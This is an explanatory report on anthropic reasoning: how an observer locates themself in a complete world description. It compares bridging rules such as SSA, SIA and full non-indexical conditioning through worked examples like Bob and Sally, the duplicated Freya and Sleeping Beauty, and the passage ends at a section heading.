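# Self-location of observers and bridging principles in anthropic reasoning

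## From a description of a world to an observer's experience

Anthropic reasoning deals with evidence that people have only because they exist as observers, at a particular place and time. It draws on probability theory and philosophy, and cosmologists need it whenever a theory describes a universe large enough to hold many observers, some of them perhaps with identical memories. Even a full description of such a universe, including all its observers, does not specify which of them you are.

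Suppose a world contains two people, Bob, who sees red, and Sally, who sees blue. You give this world probability 1 and know that you are one of the two. Your eyes are still closed, and nothing you feel or remember tells you which one you are. Most people would say that you have a one-half chance of seeing red when you open your eyes, but the description of the world does not contain that number. The description would be the same if the right answer were nine tenths.

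A *world*, or world hypothesis, is a complete third-person description of how everything is. A multiverse, which is a collection of many universes, counts as one world. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) uses the same convention, on the ground that physicists usually take the universes of a multiverse to share causes or to be capable of causal contact. A *centred world* is a world with a particular place, time or observer marked in it. Bob and Sally's case has one world and two centred worlds. A *self-locating credence* is a degree of belief about which observer, place or time in a world is your own, such as your credence that you are Bob. The philosopher David Lewis proposed treating centred worlds just as probability theory treats worlds. On his approach, the credence in a world is the sum of the credences in its centred worlds (*Does Science need Intersubjectivity?*, 2022). If you are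 certain about the world, your credences that you are Bob and that you are Sally must therefore add up to 1.

People have many experiences in a lifetime, so the candidates for being you are often observer-moments rather than whole people. An *observer-moment* is one observer during a period short enough to contain a single experience. For example, Bob looking at red is one observer-moment and Bob at lunch is another.

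Most everyday doubts about one's position are doubts about what the world is like, whereas for Bob and Sally no fact about the world is still in doubt. In Adlam's example, a person wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. In every possible world this person wakes at exactly one time on a given morning, so the doubt is about which world is actual, and facts about human sleep bear on it.

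Physicists meet the same gap when they test a cosmological theory. A quantum state and a law of dynamics give probabilities for what the universe contains, which *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009) calls third-person predictions. If the universe contains several systems with exactly our data, we can't tell from these probabilities which one we are, so the paper concludes that we need a further assumption to connect them with what we will observe. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) identifies part of this assumption. If the universe is large enough to duplicate us, we have to specify whether our situation is typical of the others. More generally, a *bridging rule* is whatever one must add to a world hypothesis to get probabilities for an observer's experience.

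### The three parts of a bridging rule

Write w for a world, i for a physical system in that world, and e for an experience such as seeing red. Most of the views on self-location fit into one formula:

P(w, i | e) ∝ P(w) · q(i, w) · [E(i, w) = e]

The left side is your credence, once you have experience e, that w is the actual world and that you are system i in it. On the right side:

- P(w) is the credence you give to the world on its third-person description alone.
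- The letter i ranges only over the systems that count as candidates for being you. Picking them out is the *selection*.
- q(i, w) is the weight that candidate i receives in world w, a number that is zero or larger. This is the *weighting*.
- E(i, w) is the experience that goes with the physical state of system i. This is the *translation*.
- The square bracket equals 1 if that experience is e and 0 if it is not, so it removes every candidate whose experience differs from yours.

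The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each credence is its product divided by the sum of all the products. This report introduces the division into selection, weighting and translation to compare views. Many authors treat two of the parts as one.

In this example, P(w) is 1 and the two candidates are Bob and Sally. Before you open your eyes, the probability that you will see red is Bob's share of the total weight. This is one half if the weights are equal, and nine tenths if Bob's weight is 9 and Sally's is 1. Once you see red, the bracket removes Sally, and you are certain that you are Bob as long as his weight is positive.

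When more than one world is possible, the experience also changes your credence in each world. Suppose there is a second world in which Bob and Sally both see red. If each world has probability 1/2 and each person has equal weight, seeing red rules out one of the four candidates, Sally in the first world. Two of the remaining three are in the second world, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

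The weights in a world need not sum to 1. Suppose two worlds each have probability 1/2. One contains only Bob, who sees red, and the other contains Bob and Sally, who both see red. If the weights in each world sum to 1, both worlds still have probability 1/2 after conditioning on seeing red. If every candidate has weight 1 wherever it occurs, the probability of the larger world rises to 2/3. The best-known rules for counting observers, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), differ on this choice. When the total is not 1, the weights both divide a world's credence among its inhabitants and raise or lower the credence of the world as a whole.

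Selection is easy to overlook because the example comes with two named people. A particle-level description contains a vast number of overlapping physical systems, including Bob's brain, half of that brain, his retina, and Bob together with his chair, and none of them is labeled "Bob". If a dog in the room with Sally sees blue and counts as a candidate with the same weight as each human, the probability of red falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Some uses of the formula don't involve minds. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) remark in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that one can study a single rock and draw conclusions about rocks in general, and the set of candidates is then the set of objects that the rock can represent.

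The same paper gives an example of a weighting. A simulation may or may not produce beings. If it does, the program picks one uniformly at random and gives you that being's details as your data, so each being in a world with N beings has weight 1/N. Brewer and colleagues factor the resulting likelihood into the probability that someone with precisely your details exists and the probability of selecting that person from everyone who exists.

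They illustrate it with Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every biographical detail, so for N_Wales people the existence factor is N_Wales · ε. If the candidates are the inhabitants of Wales and the United States, the selection factor is 1/(N_Wales + N_USA). The product is proportional to the Welsh share of the joint population. If Alice initially spreads her credence evenly over all possible shares, her credence that Wales has the larger population rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This modest change comes entirely from the assumption that every inhabitant should be treated alike. Brewer and colleagues defend the assumption by symmetry, just as one gives each of three closed doors a one-third chance of hiding a prize without believing that the prize was placed at random.

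Even after the candidate observers and their weights are settled, the physical description still has to be translated into experiences. Physics describes the light that reaches Bob's eyes and the activity of his nerve cells, but not in terms of experiences such as seeing red. If Bob has weight 9 and sees red, and Sally has weight 1 and sees blue, the probability of seeing red is nine tenths. Swapping which experience goes with which nerve activity would lower that probability to one tenth, even though the world would be physically identical.

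### The universal prior

The factor P(w) also needs a source. A proposal that recurs throughout the subject is the *universal prior*, which goes back to work that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Some authors also use it to obtain the weights.

The universal prior applies to data in the form of a string of bits. It is roughly the chance that a universal Turing machine's output begins with that string when the machine runs a program of random bits, each chosen by a coin toss. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run.

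A particular n-bit program has a 2^-n chance of coming up, because each bit has a chance of one half. For these chances to behave like probabilities, the programs have to be *prefix-free*, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. If every string counted as a program, the two strings of length one would contribute 1, the four strings of length two another 1, and so on, so the sum would grow without limit.

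Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the definition for a machine U and a string b:

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^-ℓ(ρ)

The sum runs over the minimal programs ρ that make U print a string beginning with b, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ in bits. A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it already does this. A string gets a high value if it has a short program or many programs. The predicted probability that a 1 follows a string x is the value of x followed by 1, divided by the value of x alone. Neth's toy example is a run of zeros. Two short lines of Python print zeros for ever, while printing ten zeros and then endless ones takes a longer program with a counter. If programs like these are the shortest, the prior favours another zero after ten zeros.

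That "if" matters, because the length of a program depends on the machine. Neth points out that on a suitably odd machine the zeros followed by ones have the shorter program. Any universal machine can imitate any other once it has read a fixed opening string, called a compiler. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, infers that the choice of machine is not important, since two machines' values for the same string differ by at most a constant factor. But a 1,000-bit compiler allows a factor as large as 2^1000, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that for a single given string the ratio can be anything if one picks the two machines after the string. Convergence theorems offer some reassurance about predictions from a long run of data, but little about a case like Bob and Sally's, where a difference of three bits between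 two descriptions already means odds of 8 to 1.

No computer can calculate a string's universal prior exactly, because doing so requires knowing whether each program will ever print the string, and no general method can determine this for every program. A computer can approach the value from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-n whenever a minimal program of n bits prints the string.

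Predictions are ratios of such values, and they cannot even be approximated from below. Sterkenburg's proof assumes that they can, and uses the approximation to build a sequence on which they fail. The procedure writes ones until the approximation shows that the probability of another one exceeds 1/2, then writes a zero, and repeats. Since this procedure is a program, the sequence is computable, and Solomonoff's predictions eventually become accurate on every computable sequence. Yet on this one they favour the wrong bit infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

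### Programs for worlds and programs for data

The universal prior assigns a value to any string, so the result depends on which string one chooses. Suppose Bob sees red at every moment and Sally sees blue. With 1 for red and 0 for blue, one can record the history of their world by writing Bob's colour and then Sally's at each moment, which gives 101010 and so on. A very short program prints this history, but it prints neither Bob's data, 111111, nor Sally's, 000000. As a prediction of what somebody sees, its output fits an observer who sees red and blue alternate, and this world contains no such observer.

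To get Bob's data, one has to add an instruction to keep the odd-numbered bits, or the even-numbered bits for Sally's. Such an addition is a *location program*, the part of a program that picks one observer's data out of a simulated world. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, explicitly uses separate programs for the world and the observer. Program q prints a universe u, and program s reads u and prints the observations o of one observer, for whom a video camera can stand in. Program s has to include the camera's location, its orientation and what it can perceive, so it covers translation as well as location.

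A third program, "print 1 for ever", produces Bob's data without describing a world. The universal prior over data includes this program too, and here it is shorter than the world's program and the location program combined. The shortest program for data as rich as a human life may well be of a different kind.

Hutter shows that a program for a world can be of little use on its own. A few lines of code can print the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on without end), and every finite string occurs somewhere in the output. If the complete history of our universe fits into a finite string, it occurs there too, along with every false history. An observer who knew they were at the middle of the stretch 001011011 could predict 0010 to their left and 1011 to their right. But a history u is at position u in the list, so stating the position requires writing out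 the history, and the program that gives the location is about as long as the history it was supposed to predict.

Schmidhuber's program for running all computable universes is similar. It gives the first program every second step of computing time, the second program every second step of what is left, and so on. Schmidhuber's program needs far less code than a program for almost any single universe with its own particular random events, but an observer who knows only this program has no idea what will come next.

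In Bob and Sally's toy world, the instruction about odd and even bits selects the candidates, the convention that 1 means red translates the bits into colors, and the lengths of the two instructions could be used to weight the candidates. The string 101010 supplies none of these three parts. The question for any account of self-location is therefore which parts can be derived from the world's description or the rules of probability, which must be assumed, and which can be avoided.

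## Can a complete description of a world say which observer you are?

If you could work out which observer you are from a complete description of a world, you wouldn't need to weight the observers in that world. The argument that you can't work this out grew out of the philosophy of language. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he formed a belief he would express as "I am making a mess".

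*Indexicals* are words such as "I", "now" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry argues that the indexical in his explanation is essential. "I came to believe that John Perry was making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and this brings "I" back in. A richer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", has the same problem, because he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might also have been false. If he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, and forgotten both, it would not have described him, but he would still have been making a mess.

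Perry uses the term *locating beliefs* for beliefs about who, where and when one is. Two lost campers may believe exactly the same sentences in a guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

A complete description, unlike a guidebook, would include the fact that two campers with certain names are at a certain lake on a certain day. Campers who know their own names and the date could then settle their dispute by looking it up. Adlam calls such doubts superficially self-locating, as opposed to pure self-location, where no fact about the world is in doubt. Lewis (1979) gives an example of the pure kind in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods live on different mountains, A and B, and both know every fact that can be stated in the third person, including that one god lives on A and the other on B. Yet, as Lewis puts it, "neither one knows which of the two he is".

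The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- **Premise 1.** All observers in a world can accept the same complete third-person description of it, and they are all correct to do so.
- **Premise 2.** If the world has two or more observers, the true answer to "Which one am I?" differs from one observer to another.
- **Conclusion.** In such a world, the description does not entail the true answer for any observer.

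If the description entailed "I am the god on mountain A", the god on mountain B could also derive this sentence, and he would be wrong.

This conclusion leaves open what kind of thing the description is missing. Lewis held that the objects of belief are properties rather than propositions, a view Turner (2009) calls the property theory in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. On this theory, a god who finds out where he lives begins to ascribe to himself the property of living on mountain A, without learning any new proposition about the world. Perry instead distinguishes what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. An onlooker in the supermarket can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess without being in the state that makes someone check their own cart.

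### Does the description leave out a fact?

List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, makes the stronger claim that the missing item is a fact. The argument uses the notion of *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first could not be different without some difference in the second. For example, the shapes in a printed image supervene on the positions of the dots, because a triangle cannot become a circle while every dot stays where it is. Physicalism, as List defines it, is the thesis that all facts supervene on the physical facts in this way. The argument against it runs as follows:

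1. Some facts about subjective experience are first-personal and indexical.
2. Physical facts, as people ordinarily understand them, are third-personal and non-indexical.
3. Facts that are first-personal and indexical don't supervene on facts that are neither.
4. Therefore some facts about subjective experience do not supervene on physical facts, and physicalism is false.

Centred worlds make the third premise precise. One can represent a third-person fact by the set of worlds in which it holds, while "I am Bob" requires a set of centred worlds. The centred world marked at Bob and the one marked at Sally contain the same world, so they agree on every third-person fact. However, "I am Bob" is true only in the one marked at Bob, so its truth does not supervene on the third-person facts.

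Adding more third-person facts doesn't change this. List notes that the argument also counts against standard forms of dualism, the view that minds are something more than matter. If the description of Bob and Sally's world also listed two souls with all their experiences, it still wouldn't specify which soul is yours.

Critics can reject the first premise by denying that any facts are first-personal. On a widely held theory of indexicals, "I see a red tomato", when Christian List says it, expresses the same fact as "Christian sees a red tomato", and only the way the speaker presents the fact differs. List replies with a remark by the philosopher David Chalmers that what needs explaining is the world as one finds it. This reply restates List's view more than it defends it, and it gives someone who recognises only objective facts little reason to change their mind.

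We don't need to settle this dispute to address the question of self-location. List points out that the third premise can be conditional: if there are first-personal facts, they don't supervene on third-personal ones. If there are none, the description of Bob and Sally's world leaves out no facts, but Bob still can't tell from it what colour he will see when he opens his eyes.

### Freya and the duplicating machine

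In most experiments, physicists can ignore this gap, because anyone can check a prediction from outside. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, a paper they revised in June 2026, describe a case where this isn't possible. It involves no quantum physics:

1. A woman named Freya enters a closed laboratory.
2. A machine duplicates her, so that there are now two identical Freyas, both asleep.
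3. One Freya wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green room, and each looks at the colour.
4. Both go back to sleep, and the experimenters erase their memories of the rooms.
5. The machine merges the two into a single Freya, who wakes up in an exit room and remembers neither colour.

Before the duplication, Freya may wonder which colour she will see. Classical physics can describe everything that happens to both bodies, but it has no variable for "the colour that Freya will see". It has one variable for what she sees before the duplication and one for what each copy sees afterwards. Jones and Müller conclude that any probability between 0 and 1 that Freya will see green is consistent with everything outside observers can measure.

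Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because every run has one Freya in a blue room and one in a green room. An experimenter could enter the machine to collect statistics, without the erasing and merging. If every copy went through again each round, ten rounds would produce 1,024 experimenters, whose notebooks would together contain every possible sequence of ten colours. The experimenters would already need a weighting to decide which notebook is representative.

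The obvious answer is one half. It follows from the philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to centred worlds that belong to the same world and that they can't tell apart from the inside. Jones and Müller treat this principle as an addition to classical physics. They note that it doesn't strictly apply to Freya before the duplication, when there is only one of her. It applies when both copies exist and neither has opened her eyes, but Freya can adopt in advance the credence that both will have then.

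Two views of personal identity bear on the suspicion that the puzzle comes from using the name "Freya" for several people, but neither supplies a probability. Derek Parfit thought that when a person is duplicated, there may be no answer to which copy is the original person. He also thought that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, so someone who agrees with him still has a reason to ask what to expect. David Lewis held that persons are extended in time and that two persons share a body until it divides. On his view, Freya is already uncertain which of two people she is when she walks into the laboratory.

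For some experiments, a theory does not provide a joint probabilistic description of what all the agents observe. Jones and Müller call this general difficulty *Restriction A*. With a single agent, it means that the theory gives no probabilities for that agent's observations. With several agents, each may have probabilities for their own observations, perhaps from an additional rule, but no single distribution contains them all.

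The paper's title refers to a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. A friend measures a quantum system in a closed laboratory and sees a definite result, while Wigner, outside, has to describe the friend and the system as a superposition of both possible results. The friend can come out and report the result, and quantum theory gives joint probabilities for what the two of them see, so this original version isn't a case of Restriction A.

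The restriction does apply to extended versions, in which Wigner can reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, including the friend's memory, and then make a measurement incompatible with the friend's. For one such version, physicists have proved that if distant choices don't affect local results and the experimenters choose their measurements freely, the predictions of quantum theory rule out any joint distribution over all the agents' results. Any future theory that makes the same predictions must therefore be subject to Restriction A or violate one of these assumptions.

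Jones and Müller make a weaker claim about Freya, that current classical physics doesn't give her a probability. They leave open whether a future theory could. In one respect, though, her case is worse than that of Wigner's friend, who can at least calculate the probabilities of the first measurement from quantum theory.

Adding a rule such as Elga's gives Freya a number, but can lead to conflict when a second person is involved. In a second experiment by Jones and Müller, Freya and Wigner fall asleep and a machine makes N copies of the pair, each in a separate laboratory. Each laboratory has a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine makes one more copy of that laboratory's Freya, but not of its Wigner. Then everyone wakes up and states a credence that the coin in their laboratory landed tails.

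If N is large, about N/2 laboratories show tails and contain one Freya each, and about N/2 show heads and contain two. A Freya who thinks she is equally likely to be any of the copies gives tails a probability of (N/2)/(N/2 + N) = 1/3, while Wigner gives it 1/2. A 66-cent ticket that pays one dollar on heads is a good buy for every Freya and a bad one for every Wigner.

Next, suppose that each Freya learns the number of her laboratory before the coin toss. Jones and Müller assume that this information is irrelevant and leaves her credence in tails at 1/3, or at 1/(M + 1) if heads produces M Freyas instead of two. They argue that she is in the same position as a Freya in an experiment with one laboratory. In that experiment, Freya and Wigner know the same things about the same coin, but she gives tails 1/3 and he gives it 1/2. No joint distribution can include both probabilities, because in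 a single laboratory Freya sees tails exactly when Wigner does. Jones and Müller infer that one has to give up equal credence for copies, the assumption about irrelevant information, or the principle that people with the same knowledge and the same theory can adopt each other's confident predictions.

The step from many laboratories to one is open to doubt. If the weights of Freya's copies add up to 1 in each world, she gives tails a credence of 1/2 when there is only one laboratory, and agrees with Wigner. But her credence in tails falls to 5/12 with two laboratories and approaches 1/3 with many, even if she and Wigner both know their laboratory's number. Normalising the weights therefore doesn't remove the conflict in general. Denying that the two credences must match is more promising. Jones and Müller themselves remark that the result looks less paradoxical if each person asks, "Will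 I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?" Freya's question is then about centred worlds marked at a Freya, while Wigner's is about centred worlds marked at a Wigner.

The choice of rule has consequences in cosmology. Some models predict that random fluctuations will produce far more brains with exactly our memories, called Boltzmann brains, than there are ordinary observers. A common argument against these models is that if they were true, we would probably be Boltzmann brains and should expect our surroundings to dissolve into thermal noise soon. Jones and Müller point out that "probably" depends on giving every copy equal credence, which no physical law implies. Müller has proposed a rule that weights possible futures by the universal prior, and under that rule we should expect our surroundings not to dissolve soon.

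### Acting without "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action without the First Person Perspective*, deny that indexical beliefs are necessary for action. In their example, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation includes his beliefs "I am François" and "I am about to be shot". In the impersonal explanation, François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that ducking will save François, so François ducks. They consider this explanation complete.

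Cappelen and Dever suggest a way to explain why this wish moves François's body when his many wishes about other people don't. Each agent could have an inventory of actions that it can perform. An intention that matches an item in the inventory leads to action, and other intentions don't. They present this as only one way action could work. In another, a helpful god moves François under the table whenever his third-person beliefs and desires make that sensible. One possible case is enough, because they are arguing against a claim of necessity. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he had in mind in 1979.

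The inventory model works surprisingly well for Bob and Sally. Suppose that Bob, with his eyes closed, has to bet on the colour he will see. He believes that Bob will win by betting on red and Sally by betting on blue, and he wants both to win. His inventory contains "Bob bets on red" but not "Sally bets on blue", so he bets on red and wins. He does not need a belief about which of the two he is, because his intentions about Bob are physically connected to Bob's hand.

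This solution fails for exact copies. Just before the two Freyas open their eyes, their brains are in the same state. If both have to name the colour of their room, they have the same beliefs and the same inventory, so unless chance intervenes they name the same colour and one of them is wrong. A helpful god could still move them differently, but only because it has information that neither Freya has. Cappelen and Dever may well be right that action doesn't require indexical beliefs, but their examples don't give either Freya a way to infer her room from a description of the world.

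### When only one observer fits

A different reply is that a complete description is enough if exactly one system in the world has your total experience, including all your memories. You know your own experience, so if the description shows that only one system has it, you can infer that you are that system. Lewis's gods could do this if the views from their mountains differed and each god could see his own. Radford Neal's proposal to condition on everything one remembers also uses the fact that such detailed memories rarely occur twice.

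Perry's objection in the bearded philosopher example applies here too. Even if a description fits only one person, you still need the belief "I am the one it fits" to locate yourself. In this case that belief is easy to obtain, because you know you have the experience without consulting the description.

If your experience is unique, the bracket in the formula for P(w, i | e) removes every candidate in the world except one. As long as that candidate's weight is positive, its share of the remaining weight is 1, so the weighting has no effect within a single world.

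The way people are weighted can affect the relative probabilities of worlds. Suppose two worlds each have probability 1/2. In the first there is only Bob, who sees red. In the second, Bob sees red and Sally sees blue. You see red, so exactly one person in each world has your experience. If every person has weight 1, the two worlds remain equally probable. If the weights in each world add up to 1, with Bob having weight 1 in the first world and 1/2 in the second, the probability of the second world falls to 1/3.

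You need selection and translation even if you are certain which world is actual. Suppose you see red and want to find yourself in a physical description of Bob and Sally's world that mentions no experiences. If the correct translation leads you to conclude that you are Bob, one that swaps the two colours would lead you to conclude with the same certainty that you are Sally.

Whether only one system fits depends on which systems count as candidates. Suppose Bob's brain is one candidate, and his brain together with his chair is another that has the same experience. Then two systems fit, and the weighting matters again. One can exclude the brain with the chair, or treat both candidates as one observer, but either choice is part of a bridging rule.

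Having a unique experience now may also do little to help you predict your next one. Before Freya enters the machine, she can be the only person in the universe with her memories, so she can easily find herself in the description. She still has no probability for seeing green, because the one system that fits her experience has two successors.

Bob therefore can't derive the colour he is about to see from the third-person description alone, whoever is right in List's disagreement with Cappelen and Dever about whether "I am Bob" states a further fact, or whether anyone needs to believe it in order to act. If his experience is unique, he can find himself in the description using a selection and a translation. If it isn't, he also needs a weighting. None of these arguments shows that there is a single correct weighting, or that he is entitled to any probability at all.

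## Rules that count observers

Bob would have a probability of seeing red if there were a general rule for weighting observers. Several such rules exist, and each adds a single principle to a world hypothesis. The best known is the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated. Under SSA, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class. The *reference class* is the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. If C(w) is the number of its members in world w, SSA sets

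q(i, w) = 1/C(w)

for each member and 0 for everyone else. The weights therefore add up to 1 in every world that has any members.

The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) treats your existence as evidence for worlds with many observers. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, writes it as an adjustment to SSA that multiplies the prior probability of each world by C(w) and then samples as before. The factors C(w) and 1/C(w) cancel, so every observer has weight q(i, w) = 1. Neal calls this combination SSA+SIA, but it is often called just SIA, as it is below.

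An observer can also be unsure what time it is. Bostrom applies the sampling rule to observer-moments in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, and calls the result the strong self-sampling assumption. His example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only person who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2 and can't remember how long he has been anywhere. Two thirds of his observer-moments are in Room 1, so at every moment his credence that he is in Room 1 should be 2/3. Observer-moments can last five seconds or an hour, provided they are all the same length.

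### One coin and two rooms

A fair coin toss determines how many observers exist. On heads, a machine creates one observer, in room 1. On tails, it creates one in room 1 and one in room 2. You wake up knowing all this, but you haven't yet seen your room number.

Suppose the reference class contains only the people in the rooms. Under SSA, the observer on heads gets a weight of 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, and each of the two observers on tails gets 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, so your credence in heads is 1/2. If you then learn that you are in room 1, the candidate in room 2 is ruled out, and your credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Under SIA, each of the three candidates gets a weight of 1/2, so your credence in heads starts at 1/3 and rises to 1/2 when you learn that you are in room 1.

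The *Sleeping Beauty problem* raises the same dispute with days in place of rooms. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, wake her again on Tuesday after erasing her memory of Monday. Halfers say that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2, and thirders say 1/3. Since she wakes on Monday either way, the experimenters can wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. A halfer who learns that it is Monday and conditions on this in the usual way will then give heads 2/3, although nobody has tossed the coin yet. David Lewis accepted this consequence, which Neal finds ridiculous.

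Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, shows what each side has to give up. Let a be your credence in heads and room 1, and b your credence in tails and room 1. Your credence in tails and room 2 is then 1 − a − b. Three principles seem reasonable:

- Indifference: given tails, you are equally likely to be in either room, so b = 1 − a − b.
- Equivalent information: suppose an outsider decides in advance to phone room 1, and you answer. You now know the same relevant facts, so you should agree about the coin. The outsider has learned nothing from your answer, because room 1 is always occupied, so a = b.
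- Fair coin: before you learn your room, your credence in heads should equal the coin's chance, so a = 1/2.

Indifference and equivalent information give a = b = 1/3, the SIA values. Indifference and the fair coin principle give a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, the SSA values. The fair coin principle and equivalent information give a = b = 1/2, so you must be certain that you are not in room 2. Barlow proves that one probability distribution can satisfy all these principles only if the number of observers, when there are any, is fixed.

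Rejecting equivalent information can make two participants disagree. In an example by the philosopher John Pittard, which Barlow analyses, experimenters secretly pick one of four sleepers at random as the "Waker". They wake the Waker three times during the night, each time with a different one of the other three, and erase everyone's memory after each meeting. Suppose Anna wakes up and finds Bea awake too, so one of them must be the Waker. By symmetry, one would expect each to give herself a probability of 1/2, and SIA gives the same result. The halfer rule divides Anna's 1/4 chance of being the Waker among three meetings, which leaves 1/12 for the meeting with Bea. If Bea is the Waker, Anna wakes only once, so their meeting gets Bea's full 1/4. Anna therefore gives herself 1/4 and Bea 3/4, while Bea gives the opposite answer, even after they have told each other everything they know. Pittard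 accepts this and remains a halfer.

Neal also supports 1/3 with a case that involves no memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin. On tails he has a child with each of two women, who live in different ports. On heads he has only one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and don't know which port the book lists first. Your mother was certain to have his child on tails but had only a 1/2 chance on heads, so after having one she gives heads a probability of 1/3. Neal sees no reason for you to disagree with her. If you look in the book and find your own port listed first, you both raise that probability to 1/2, as Beauty does under SIA when she learns that it is Monday.

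### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal agrees with the answers SIA gives in these cases but considers both SSA and SIA ad hoc. He proposes *Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (FNC), in which you condition on the fact that somebody in the world has all your memories, including apparently irrelevant ones, but not on the fact that this somebody is you.

Neal uses an example to show why the irrelevant memories have to be included. You take part in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely beforehand. Everyone tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects is 0.069, about seven times that of one subject. But your sequence shouldn't matter, because you were bound to get some sequence. The relevant evidence is that the experimenters recruited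 you, which is 20 times as likely with 20 subjects as with one. If you also condition on your age, your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding, any given subject is very unlikely to match you. The chance that somebody matches you is then almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects, so the probability of 20 subjects rises to 0.095, 20 times that of one subject.

To write FNC as a choice of q, let each world specify everyone's memories, and let M(w) be the number of observers in w whose memories are exactly yours. FNC eliminates worlds where M(w) is zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Giving each matching observer a weight of q(i, w) = 1/M(w) has this effect. Neal's rule gives probabilities only for worlds, so dividing the weight equally among matching observers is an addition to it.

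Neal also mentions an alternative, *Full Indexical Conditioning* (FIC), in which you condition on who you are as well. Brewer and colleagues develop this into a rule that multiplies an existence factor by a selection factor, where the selection is from the reference class. In a fully specified world, each member of the class has weight 1/C(w), as in SSA. In practice, FIC differs from SSA in the data used. Someone applying SSA to Alice would typically condition on a Welsh person having been selected, while someone applying FIC would use every detail of Alice's life.

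Suppose each observer in the coin case has a small chance ε of having exactly your memories, independently of the others. You haven't seen your room number yet, so those memories don't include it.

- FNC: the chance that someone has your memories is ε on heads and 1 − (1 − ε)², or 2ε − ε², on tails. Your credence in heads is ε/(3ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε), slightly more than 1/3.
- FIC: on heads, the existence factor is ε and the selection factor is 1. On tails, they are about 2ε and about 1/2, and their product is exactly ε. Your credence in heads is 1/2.

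After you read "room 1", your memories include the number, so the observer in room 2 can't have the same memories. Under FNC, the chance that some observer has your memories is now the same on heads and tails, so heads has probability 1/2. Under FIC, the selection factor on tails is still 1/2, so heads has probability 2/3.

| Rule | Weight q(i, w) | Heads, room unknown | Heads, after "room 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
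| SSA | 1/C(w) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| FNC | 1/M(w) for observers with your memories | 1/(3 − ε) | 1/2 |
| FIC | 1/C(w) | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Brewer and colleagues would usually skip the step from 1/2 to 2/3. They include everything Alice knows in the definition of Alice, because she may have known a fact for as long as she can remember. If she has always known that she is in room 1, she never has a reason to assign heads a probability of 1/2.

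### Observers with the same memories

If the observers are exact copies, everyone in the rooms is certain to have your memories, so ε is 1 and FNC gives heads a credence of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The online post *Anthropics* objects that FNC is then inconsistent over time, because your present credence differs from the one you should expect to have later.

One can see this by adding to each room a lamp that lights up red or blue at random. The chance that somebody sees red is 1/2 on heads and 3/4 on tails, so seeing red lowers your credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/5, and seeing blue does the same. You know before looking that your credence will fall to 2/5 whatever you see, so you have good reason to hold that credence already.

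Barlow explains that the error in such cases comes from conditioning on "Somebody sees red", which is a weaker statement than "I see red". In general, one has to condition on the strongest statement one knows to be true. If no two observers can have the same data, both statements lead to the same probabilities, and FNC agrees exactly with the thirder rule.

Neal replies that real observers differ. Even if Beauty's two awakenings are alike in every way she considers relevant, a fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. He estimates that the universe would have to be about 10^30,000,000,000 times larger than the part we can observe before it was likely to contain someone else with your memories. This makes FNC a reasonable approximation for most practical purposes. It helps less with Freya's two copies, or with cosmological models in which space is infinite.

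In such models every possible observation occurs somewhere, including misleading ones made by what Bostrom calls freak observers. Suppose nearly everyone measures a physical constant correctly, and our measurements agree with one theory of its value. Under a rival theory, a few freak observers still get our result by accident. Both theories then imply that somebody has exactly our memories, so under FNC the measurement can't help us choose between them.

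Bostrom examines the same weighting as a version of SSA whose reference class contains only observers you can't distinguish from yourself. *Observation Selection Theory* rejects it for this reason. A usable reference class has to include some people whose observations differ from yours.

### Who belongs to the reference class?

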